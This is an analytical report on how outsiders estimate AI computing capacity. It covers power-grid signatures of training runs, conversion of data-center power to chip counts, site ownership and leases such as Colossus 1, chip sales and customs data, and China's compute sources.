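Grid operators have recorded oscillations near data centers, but the cause is often unclear. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations* cites monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz, a frequency that fits the training cycle well. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the grid's reliability, warns in a white paper that demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts during training, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

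Other cases are harder to connect with training. *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (Mishra, 2025) describes an event on Dominion Energy's grid, in a region with many data centers. It stopped after two hours without any action by the operators. An ERCOT presentation by Yazdanpanah (2025) shows a large load in Texas whose power oscillated by about 50 MW at about 23 Hz.

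Both frequencies are far above the range Choukse and colleagues measured. Chatterjee (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, includes 5–59 Hz among the frequencies data centers can induce, so a connection with AI work is possible. But ESIG, an association of grid specialists, notes that backup power equipment can also trigger oscillations, so a fast oscillation at a data center is poor evidence of training.

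Vanfretti (2026) analyzed power swings at a data center's substation, also on Dominion's grid. The swings drew attention after a nearby line failed, so they first looked like grid instability. Longer measurements showed that they probably came from cycling in the data center's own load. Identifying this likely source took extra work even with detailed substation data.

PNNL (2026) warns that standard grid sensors can also make oscillations look smaller than they are, because the sensors filter the signal. More detailed recordings avoid this but produce huge amounts of data. ESIG wants high-resolution meters at data centers as well as on the lines that supply them, which suggests that many grid operators don't yet have the data to answer these questions.

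Grid power can also be a misleading measure of activity. On July 22, 2026, a transmission line failed in Northern Virginia and many data centers switched to backup power. PJM reports that demand initially dropped by 2,970 MW. Backup systems are designed to keep a facility computing through such an event, as Power Magazine explains. An observer who looked only at the grid would have seen that load disappear, although the servers could have been as busy as before.

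### Could an outsider tell training from inference?

The best evidence in favor comes from Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*. They look for training runs spread over several data centers, using the power readings that utilities already collect from substations through a system called SCADA. If the sites are working on the same job, their power use should rise and fall together.

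The method removes slow changes from each site's readings, then measures how much of the remaining variation the sites share. For sites with equal variation and the same correlation between every pair, the result is

Synchronization Index = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N

where N is the number of substations and ρ is the correlation. With three independent substations, the index is 1/3. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the index rises to about 0.87. The method triggers an alarm when the index stays high for long enough, and also estimates how much each substation contributed.

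Chaudhary and colleagues tested the index on a simulated grid with three AI data centers and found that it separated synchronized periods from normal ones much better than chance. They haven't shown that it works on a real grid. They also describe power as spiking while GPUs exchange data during training, whereas Choukse and colleagues found that it drops in production. The index would rise in either case, but the simulated loads may not resemble real ones closely. With one reading per second, a utility also can't properly record cycles shorter than two seconds, and much of the swing that Choukse and colleagues measured is faster than that.

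The method doesn't help with a run inside one data center, because there is no second substation to compare with the first. It also needs readings that utilities normally keep private. An outsider can measure the grid's voltage and frequency at an ordinary socket, and an event as large as the one in Virginia might be visible there. A swing of 67 MW would be much harder to detect, and the grid's frequency alone wouldn't reveal which site had caused it.

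Operators also have good reasons to remove the signal, since large swings can damage turbines and violate a utility's limits. Choukse and colleagues tested or simulated three ways to do it:

- **Extra work.** Software gives the GPUs additional calculations whenever their power starts to fall. It can keep them at full power, but it wastes energy if the calculations have no use.
- **A minimum power setting.** Nvidia's GB200 can hold each GPU at up to 90% of its rated power. In a simulation with that setting, the run used 10.5% more energy.
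- **Batteries in the racks.** These charge during the exchange of data and discharge during the calculations, so they waste little energy, but they add to the cost.

Even imperfect smoothing can hide training from an outside observer. At the GB200's highest smoothing setting, each GPU's power can still vary by about 20% of its rating, because brief peaks exceed the rated power. A good meter might detect that variation, but batteries could hide much of it. Training would then look like a steady load, which a busy inference site can also produce.

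Running many smaller jobs at a campus can also hide the rhythm unintentionally. If 25 equal jobs fluctuate independently, their combined fluctuation is only about five times that of one job, compared with 25 times if they were in step. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) examines whether a shared limit on power could bring such jobs into step, which would make the swings larger and easier to detect.

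Training and inference aren't always clearly separate inside a data center either. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, the model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Producing the answers is inference, so the power pattern of such a run may not resemble the one Choukse and colleagues measured.

An outsider without a meter therefore can't currently tell the two apart reliably. A strong swing at around 1 Hz would be good evidence of a large training run, but its absence would prove very little. Even inspectors with sensors inside a data center would have difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using power meters and similar sensors to check what countries do with their AI chips, but it lists predicting the power pattern of a known workload on known hardware as an open research problem.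 It treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

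## Working out which chips a site holds and who uses them

Analysts usually estimate which chips a site holds from its estimated IT power and its owner's chip purchases. They learn who uses the chips mainly from contracts and announcements.

### From megawatts to chips

To convert IT power into a number of chips, Epoch AI allows for the other equipment that shares the power:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

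For Nvidia's GB200 systems, the two overheads are the 1.53 and 1.14 given earlier, which multiply to 1.74. The site's H100e is then the chips' total peak 8-bit performance divided by that of one H100.

A site with 100 MW of IT power could be full of H100s, released in 2022, or B200s, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the power and 16-bit performance of both chips. Each chip's 8-bit performance is twice its 16-bit performance.

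| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| IT power per chip (× 1.74) | 1,218 W | 1,740 W |
| Chips on 100 MW | 82,100 | 57,500 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second per chip | 1.979 × 10^15 | 4.5 × 10^15 |
| H100e per chip | 1 | 2.27 |
| Total H100e | 82,100 | 130,700 |

The site would hold fewer B200s than H100s but would have 59% more computing capacity.

Overheads vary by server design. Epoch AI lists 139 MW for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, or 1,390 W per chip. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 Blackwell GPUs on 239 MW, or about 2,170 W each. These are the GB200 version, which draws more power and is worth about 2.53 H100e. At those rates, 100 MW would support 72,000 H100e with H100s and 116,000 with GB200s. Both totals are more than 10% below those in the table, but the Blackwell site would still have about 60% more H100e.

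Data sheets can also mislead, because Nvidia normally quotes performance "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the figure. Epoch AI halves the number because, as far as it knows, frontier training runs generally don't use sparsity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists 10 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for Nvidia's B300, another Blackwell chip. The figure without sparsity is 5 quadrillion, so anyone who used the listed one would overestimate a site's capacity by a factor of two.

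Chip names can also make counts ambiguous. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so the "110,000 GB200 processors" in SpaceX's S-1 filing could mean 110,000 GPUs or 220,000. The filing lists 210 MW of power for them, or 1.9 kW per processor. That is about right for one GPU and its share of the server but too little for two, so the filing probably means 110,000 GPUs.

A site may not be able to run all the chips a company discloses. In September 2025, xAI was replacing the air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 with cooling towers, and the third substation didn't appear to be connected. Epoch AI's timeline shows a drop from 276,000 to 209,000 H100 equivalents that month and a recovery in November, but it doesn't mention any chips being removed.

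### Inferring the chips from the owner's purchases

Most companies don't disclose which chips a particular site holds. In those cases, Epoch AI uses its estimates of which chips each company owns and assumes that chips enter service one quarter after they are sold. For a Google data center that started operating in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's TPUs, v6e and v7. For a Microsoft site that was operating by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes B200s.

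This could become circular, because some of the ownership estimates, such as those for xAI, come from data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the ownership data that doesn't depend on its data center estimates.

The method is weakest when one generation of chips is replacing another. The owner may then receive old and new chips in the same quarter, and an analyst can infer only the company-wide mix from its purchases. The owner could put all the new chips in one building and all the old ones in another. The method also assumes a one-quarter lag, so if a building's chips arrive a few months late, they may be a newer generation than the analyst expects.

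Google's sites in Nebraska and Iowa show how much depends on the assumed generation. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* (2026) each list three operating buildings with 237 MW of IT power in total, or 79 MW per building. The differences in computing capacity therefore come from the assumed chips:

| Building | Estimated start | H100e on 79 MW |
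|---|---|---|
| Papillion 1 | January 2023 | 21,000 |
| Omaha 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| Omaha 2 | November 19, 2024 | 48,000 |
| Council Bluffs 1 | November 19, 2024 | 68,000 |
| Council Bluffs 2 | June 2025 | 111,000 |
| Omaha 3 | June 30, 2026 | 111,000 |
| Council Bluffs 3 | July 7, 2026 | 160,000 |
| Omaha 5 (not yet under construction) | July 2028 | 401,000 |

Better chips explain the general rise, but the differences within two pairs of buildings are harder to explain. Omaha 2 and Council Bluffs 1 have the same start date, yet Council Bluffs 1 has about 40% more computing capacity. Omaha 3 and Council Bluffs 3 started a week apart and differ by a similar amount. A quarter ended during that week, which may explain the second difference but not the first. Epoch AI updated the Omaha page a month after the Council Bluffs page, so it may have changed its assumptions about Google's chips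 in between. Whatever the cause, the size of the gap is a reasonable indication of how uncertain the chip mix is.

Errors in the IT power estimate add to this uncertainty. If errors in the power and the chip mix each shifted the estimate of computing capacity by a factor of 1.4 in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of about two.

Operators might also replace the chips in older buildings without any visible change outside. Epoch AI's total for Omaha still counts Building 1 at its 2024 computing capacity. If Google replaced the building's chips with the mix assumed for Council Bluffs 3, that capacity would rise fourfold on the same power.

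### Computing capacity per kilowatt

Dividing H100e by IT power makes sites of different sizes comparable. The table adds a fourth Google site, from Epoch AI's *Google Lincoln* (2026).

| Site | Estimated chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Council Bluffs (East) | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 | 237 | 339,000 | 1.43 |
| Google Lincoln | TPU v6e, v7 | 141 | 198,000 | 1.40 |
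| Colossus 2 (June 2026) | Nvidia B200, B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1.18 |
| Google Omaha | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 | 237 | 199,000 | 0.84 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 0.81 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B, 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 0.48 |
| Google Papillion | TPU v4, v5e, v5p | 237 | 101,000 | 0.43 |

Colossus 2 has much more computing capacity per kilowatt than Omaha because it uses only Blackwell chips, while two of Omaha's three buildings opened in 2024 with older TPUs. Omaha's third building has about 1.4 H100e per kilowatt, more than Colossus 2. Lincoln has only the newer TPUs, so it matches Omaha's computing capacity with 60% of the power.

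Horinger's low figure reflects Huawei's less efficient chips. The site's first building opened in June 2025, so age doesn't explain the figure well. Papillion's figure is even lower, although Google designed the chips there and could have them made in the world's best factories. But Papillion is older. Its first building opened in January 2023 and the other two in 2024. A low figure can therefore mean that a site is old rather than that its owner can't get good chips.

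### Horinger and China's compute gap

Epoch AI published a report on Horinger on November 6, 2026, and summarizes it in *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers first estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment. They then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing for a delay before deployment, to estimate that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio* reports that, by Huawei's own figures, a 910C has 76% of the performance of an H100. A 910B has about half the performance of a 910C. Together the chips should therefore equal about 83,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure of 81,000.

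Both news sites give 286 MW as the capacity of Horinger's four buildings with dense cooling, three of which are running. Dividing 81,000 H100e by 286 MW would give only 0.28 H100e per kilowatt, which understates the performance of Huawei's chips because 286 MW seems to be what all four buildings could use if they were full. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger New Area. (The match with the 910C's performance figure is a coincidence.) The result is 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW that Epoch AI projects for the site when the fourth building opens.

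The occupancy rate is for the wider area, so it may be wrong for Huawei's own buildings. If those were full, the three in operation would have about 107,000 H100e. The researchers also checked their result of 286 MW against the substation (304 MW, 6% higher) and the backup generators (230 MW, 20% lower). This is decent agreement for such rough indicators.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger, mostly because it is a larger site. It has about 5.6 times as much IT power and gets about 2.5 times as much computing capacity from each kilowatt. The second figure agrees well with an independent estimate by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), who found in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Nvidia's GB200 system delivers 2.6 times as many operations per watt as Huawei's system of 910C chips.

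Xataka and TecnoAndroid both conclude that China is short of chips, not electricity. They say a Chinese data center would have only 40% of the computing capacity of an American one with the same power. This comparison doesn't prove their conclusion, because a country with plenty of electricity could make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. Better evidence comes from Epoch AI, which finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with an AI chip, currently limits how many chips Huawei can make. The partly empty racks around Horinger also fit a chip shortage, though weak demand could explain them too.

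The 7% figure is easy to overinterpret because it compares one Huawei site with the largest AI data center in the world, and Horinger isn't the largest in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100e for another site in Inner Mongolia, or 11% of Colossus 2, and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. Colossus 2 also expanded, to 1.475 million H100e by the end of November, which left Horinger with 5.5% of its capacity. According to Xataka, Epoch AI expects the gap between the US and China to narrow but not to close this decade.

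### What peak performance leaves out

Horinger's next expansion shows a weakness of H100e as a measure. Epoch AI expects Building 6 to open in early 2028 with room for 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. After adjusting for occupancy, it projects the building will add 37,000 H100e on 135 MW. That is 0.27 H100e per kilowatt, a little over half of the site's current figure, even though the chips are newer.

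The 950DT can perform 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes it worth 0.51 H100e, compared with 0.76 for the 910C. But H100e doesn't measure how fast a chip moves data. According to their specifications, the 950DT moves data to and from its memory 25% faster than the 910C and exchanges data with other chips almost four times as fast. Memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, often limits how fast a chip generates text, so the 950DT could easily be the better chip for running a chatbot.

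ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also notes that memory and software are critical to a chip's performance, but still uses H100e for lack of a better unit.

Other omissions make Huawei's chips look better than they are. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance instead of 76%. At that rate, Horinger would have only about 66,000 H100e. Developers complain that Huawei's software crashes often and lacks good documentation, and Huawei has had to send engineers to help major customers switch from Nvidia. Nvidia's H100s also fall short of their theoretical peak, reaching 70–75% of it on a basic type of calculation in tests by SemiAnalysis.

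Large clusters lose more performance because chips have to wait for each other and some of them fail. The network in Huawei's 910C system has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's equivalent. Blablová and Rahman also report many defects in Chinese chips and poor use of capacity in large Huawei clusters. As of July 2025, Huawei's disclosed training runs on its own chips had used only several thousand of them. Huawei may have improved its software since then, but Ascend chips rated at 81,000 H100e may not train a model as quickly as 81,000 real H100s.

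### Owners, operators and users

Different companies can develop a data center, own its chips and use them. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. An estimate of the computing power available to OpenAI should include Abilene, even though OpenAI owns neither the building nor the chips.

VNET runs the Ulanqab campus in Inner Mongolia, while Epoch AI lists the chips there as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. VNET has said that the campus is oriented toward large language models and handles requests related to training, which helps to show what the site is for but doesn't identify the tenant. Even at Google's own sites, Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as a "speculative" user. Google could also use the chips for its other products or rent them to cloud customers.

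The contracts that would show who uses a data center, and how much of it they use, are often secret. Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes lacks this information even when its analysis of a site is otherwise complete.

### The Colossus 1 lease

Colossus 1 changed users in 2026 without any visible change to the site. xAI built it in 2024 to train its AI model, Grok. In May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of the site's capacity, which it put at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic expected access within the month and said the chips would help serve subscribers to Claude, one of Grok's main competitors.

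Fortune (2026) explains that the owner, Elon Musk's company, was willing to rent to its rival Anthropic because it had more chips than Grok needed and Anthropic had too few to serve its customers. An analyst quoted in the article estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion.

Epoch AI has an image of Colossus 1 from June 15, about two weeks after it assumes Anthropic moved in. Epoch found no major changes since February and mentions only some new solar panels next to the building. An analyst relying on perfect images and a correct chip count would still have credited all 276,000 H100e to the wrong company.

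SpaceX's filing showed that the deal was larger than Anthropic's announcement suggested. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage, which covers capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026. The total is nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

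A newsletter article, robonomics' *SpaceX*, quotes a revised filing that puts Anthropic's capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites. Subtracting the 220,000 at Colossus 1 leaves roughly 105,000 at Colossus 2, or about a quarter of the approximately 440,000 there in June. This is an estimate, since the filing apparently doesn't divide the total between the sites, but it is much more informative than knowing only that Anthropic is one of three users.

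Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so even a correct list of users can be out of date within a few months.

### Which documents name the users

The details of the SpaceX deal became public because SpaceX was about to sell shares and had to describe its major contracts in a filing for investors. Such filings can reveal a contract's price, its length and sometimes the number of chips, but private companies don't have to make them.

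Announcements by AI developers are more common but vary in detail. In the same post, Anthropic listed its other large deals for computing capacity:

- up to 5 GW with Amazon, including nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026
- 5 GW with Google and the chip company Broadcom, starting in 2027
- $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud
- a $50 billion investment in American data centers with the cloud company Fluidstack

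None of these entries names a site. The Microsoft deal is stated in dollars rather than megawatts, so an analyst would have to guess the price of the capacity before estimating its size. Assigning Anthropic's share to particular buildings requires other evidence, such as the statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business about the chips in Indiana.

Press reports sometimes name a user before a site is finished. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. The report says DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Based on the data sheet, they would equal about 81,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now. The report is unusually useful because it gives the user, the chip type, the number of chips and their purpose. However, it relies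 on unnamed sources, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

### Renting chips in another country

A chip's location is an especially poor guide to who uses it when customers rent computing capacity across borders. US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but foreign organizations that can't buy the chips can still use them over the internet, through cloud services that run in data centers outside China.

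The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese users have remote access to about 1 million H100e in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The 2026 figure is more than three and a half times the capacity of Colossus 1 and would be about 22% of all the computing power available to China. The 2027 figure would be about 32%. The institute wants the United States to restrict this access, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem, but nobody outside the cloud companies has the records to produce a much better estimate.

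Chinese policy may also push work abroad. Beijing has told domestic technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that complies but still wants Nvidia chips has to own or rent them in another country.

Anyone who adds up the data centers on Chinese territory will therefore underestimate what Chinese developers can use, and will credit some of their capacity to the countries that host it. ChinaTalk says its estimate of China's computing power is so uncertain mainly because of remote access and chip smuggling. Better satellite images wouldn't help with remote access. For that, ChinaTalk proposes "know your customer" rules, similar to those for banks, that would let the US government find out who rents from cloud companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Washington think tank, also wants cloud companies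 to check who owns their customers, since the company that signs a rental contract may belong to another company.

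## Counting chips from sales, customs records and procurement

Adding up known data centers leaves out the sites that nobody has found. Analysts can also use supply data to estimate how many AI chips exist in total, wherever they are. A handful of companies design nearly all of these chips, and most of these companies or their suppliers report revenue to investors every quarter.

Several kinds of evidence go into such a count, and each measures something slightly different.

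| Evidence | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue divided by price | Chips delivered to the first buyer | The average price is uncertain, and revenue may include servers or software |
| Packaging and memory output | The most chips that factories could finish | Parts may sit in storage or go into other products |
| Customers' disclosures | Chips that a buyer has installed or plans to buy | Companies round, and plans change |
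| Customs records | Chips that openly cross a border | One chip may cross several borders, and smuggled chips are missing |
| Tenders and orders | Chips that a buyer wants | The chips may never arrive |

### Dividing revenue by price

The main public count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and, more recently, the Chinese company Cambricon. Nvidia matters most because it sells the most. Epoch AI estimates its sales as follows:

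1. Start with the revenue that Nvidia reports as "Compute". In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, this was $102.3 billion of the data center division's $115.3 billion. The rest was networking equipment.
2. Subtract 1–5% for software and cloud services.
3. Divide what remains among the chip generations, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors.
4. Divide each generation's revenue by its average price.

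Dividing revenue by price per chip is the last and weakest step. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and H200, Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Both prices are plausible. SemiAnalysis reported $20,000 to $23,000 for an H100 in September 2024, but Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, which earn it more per chip.

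Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined total is about 2% too low, but its computing capacity is about 7% too low because it undercounts Blackwells, each of which has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s.

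The Hopper figure isn't a fully independent test of the model, because Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions partly in response to Huang's disclosure. The Blackwell figure is a better test, and the model's estimate for Blackwell was about 15% too low.

Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting each of the two dies (pieces of silicon) in a Blackwell chip as a GPU. Anyone who multiplied 6 million by the performance of a whole chip would have calculated twice the true capacity.

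Google's AI chips, called TPUs, have no public price. Google designs them and buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their production. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts with the $12.2 billion that Broadcom earned from AI chips and networking in its 2024 fiscal year. Custom AI chips made up roughly 65–70% of that, or $8–8.5 billion. The paper then estimates Google's share and divides it by a price per chip, estimated from the cost of making a TPU and Broadcom's likely profit margin. More of the inputs are estimates than in Nvidia's case, so the result is less certain.

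TPUs also show why chip counts are a poor measure of growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The computing capacity of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips were more powerful.

### Packaging, memory and the Trainium error

Factories finish an AI chip by joining its logic dies, which do the arithmetic, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and HBM, not logic dies, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. The supply of either therefore sets an upper limit on how many chips companies could have shipped.

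Very few companies do advanced packaging for frontier AI chips or make their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the packaging, and it names only three HBM producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. China's CXMT has since begun to make some HBM too. An analyst who knows how TSMC divides its packaging capacity among customers can estimate each customer's chip output without knowing any prices.

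Amazon rents out its Trainium2 chips instead of selling them, so there is no sales revenue to divide. In January 2026, You et al. estimated that two data centers, New Carlisle in Indiana and another in Mississippi, held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They assumed that this was about half of all the Trainium2 chips in use, which gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In March, Epoch AI cut the estimate to about 1.4 million, well below that range, after taking account of Amazon's own disclosures. The correction removed roughly 0.7 million H100e.

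In early 2025, the investment bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. thought this looked too low, but it now looks closer to the actual number than their own estimate.

The error also matters for checking sites against sales, because the first Trainium estimate came from the site database and so couldn't independently check it. If the corrected total and the site estimates are both right, the two sites would hold more than 90% of all Trainium2 chips. That is possible, since Anthropic is by far the largest user of Trainium and uses New Carlisle, but it would leave few chips for Amazon's other customers and its own products, so the site estimates may be somewhat too high.

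### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives about 20 million for chips sold by the end of 2025. The first total was probably lower because its Nvidia data ended in October.

Epoch AI finds that the AI chip capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. It also estimates that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than all the companies together had sold by the end of 2025.

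For most of the database's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, but some chips are much easier to count than others. For the last quarter of 2024, the data in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* list 681,000 H100s and H200s, with a range of 580,000 to 797,000. For one type of TPU, the estimate is 301,000, with a range of 184,000 to 443,000. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

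The total doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired, but this has little effect so far. In the January 2026 table, all chips sold before 2024 add up to about 1.6 million H100e. Removing all of them would lower the total at the end of 2025 by only 8%.

The delay between sale and use matters more. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data center, where installation can take weeks or months. If chips start working one quarter after their sale, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025, and the other 4 million would have been in boxes, in transit or in unfinished halls.

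### Who owns them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the same total among companies. Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google owns the most, about a quarter of all capacity sold since 2022, and around three quarters of Google's share comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*.

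Each company's share of Nvidia's sales is less certain. Nvidia tells investors that roughly half of its data center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers but doesn't say how much each one buys. Epoch AI takes the split from financial analysts and checks it against what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. The analysts' figures gave Meta 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to about 13%. It uses 21% for Microsoft and about 9% each for Amazon and Google.

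Dividing chips among owners makes it easy to count some of them twice. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for all other owners. The mistake had added about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 5%, to the world total in the ownership database.

Rented chips cause the same problem. The ownership database assigns a chip to the cloud company that owns it, even if OpenAI or Anthropic uses it full time. Microsoft also rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers, so three companies could each truthfully count the same chip in their computing power. Adding an AI developer's capacity to its cloud provider's would inflate the total substantially. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly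 all of theirs.

### Where customs records place them

Sales figures show who bought the chips but not where they are. In October 2026, Epoch AI released a database that estimates each country's share of AI computing capacity from customs records and domestic production. Epoch estimates that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

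An older estimate based on individual sites is similar for the United States but not for China. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reported that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China had 15%. China's share may have fallen since then as American companies bought more chips and export controls tightened, or the older dataset may have included an unusually large proportion of China's machines.

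Customs data can also lead to double counting. A chip may leave the factory in one country, go into a server in a second and reach a data center in a third. Adding up every import would count that chip at least twice, so analysts have to subtract re-exports from each country's total. Customs data also miss chips that smugglers don't declare.

### Comparing the chips with the sites

Epoch AI's site database covered an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI capacity in early December 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten give a much lower figure. They write that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, and that the sites it has identified house 15%.

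One apparent reason for the gap is that 15% is a share of chips while 46% is a share of computing capacity. The newest and largest sites have the most powerful chips, so they would make up a larger share of capacity than of chips.

But the 20.2 million are probably H100-equivalents as well. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute only 1.12 million of them to China, which is too low for a count of physical chips because Nvidia has sold almost 1.5 million H20s there. The figure is about right in H100-equivalents, since China's legal imports and Huawei's chips add up to roughly 1.16 million. The 15% also matches the share of capacity that Epoch AI announced when it launched the site database in November 2025.

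Most of the difference is therefore due to the date. Epoch AI launched the database with 13 American sites and has since added many more, including some abroad, and several of the original sites have grown enormously.

More than half of the world's capacity is still not matched to a listed site. If 40 million H100e were running in December 2026, which is plausible given Epoch AI's sales estimates, the listed sites would hold about 18 million. The remaining 22 million would equal about fifteen times the capacity of Colossus 2.

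Much of this is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI hasn't listed, because it looks for the largest sites first and misses many under 100 MW. A 100 MW site with Colossus 2's mix of chips would have about 118,000 H100e, so fewer than 200 such sites would account for all 22 million. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 5,000 data centers, and a few hundred of those missing from Epoch AI's list could plausibly contain AI chips.

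The database also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. Chips sold before then account for little of the missing capacity, but owners can put new chips into old buildings. Coverage outside the United States is still limited.

Some of the missing capacity may not exist, because the 46% depends on the assumed delay between a chip's sale and its use. If installation takes longer than Epoch AI assumes, fewer chips are running and the listed sites account for a larger share of them. Errors in the sites' capacities also affect the result. The 90% interval runs from 30% to 79%, and at the top of that range only about a fifth of the capacity would be missing.

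Chips are easier to trace to their owners than to particular buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't assign 4.5 million H100e to individual companies, and 3.36 million of these were outside the Chinese total. Those 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners, so the figure is a rough upper limit on the capacity hidden clusters could have held at the time.

### China's four sources of computing power

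China is the hardest case, because its companies get computing power in several ways and some of them are illegal. ChinaTalk estimates each source separately:

| Source | H100e (median) | 90% range | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Chipmakers' sales to China |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulations based on reported cases |
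| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Reported and estimated shipments |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on known overseas clusters |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum of the above |

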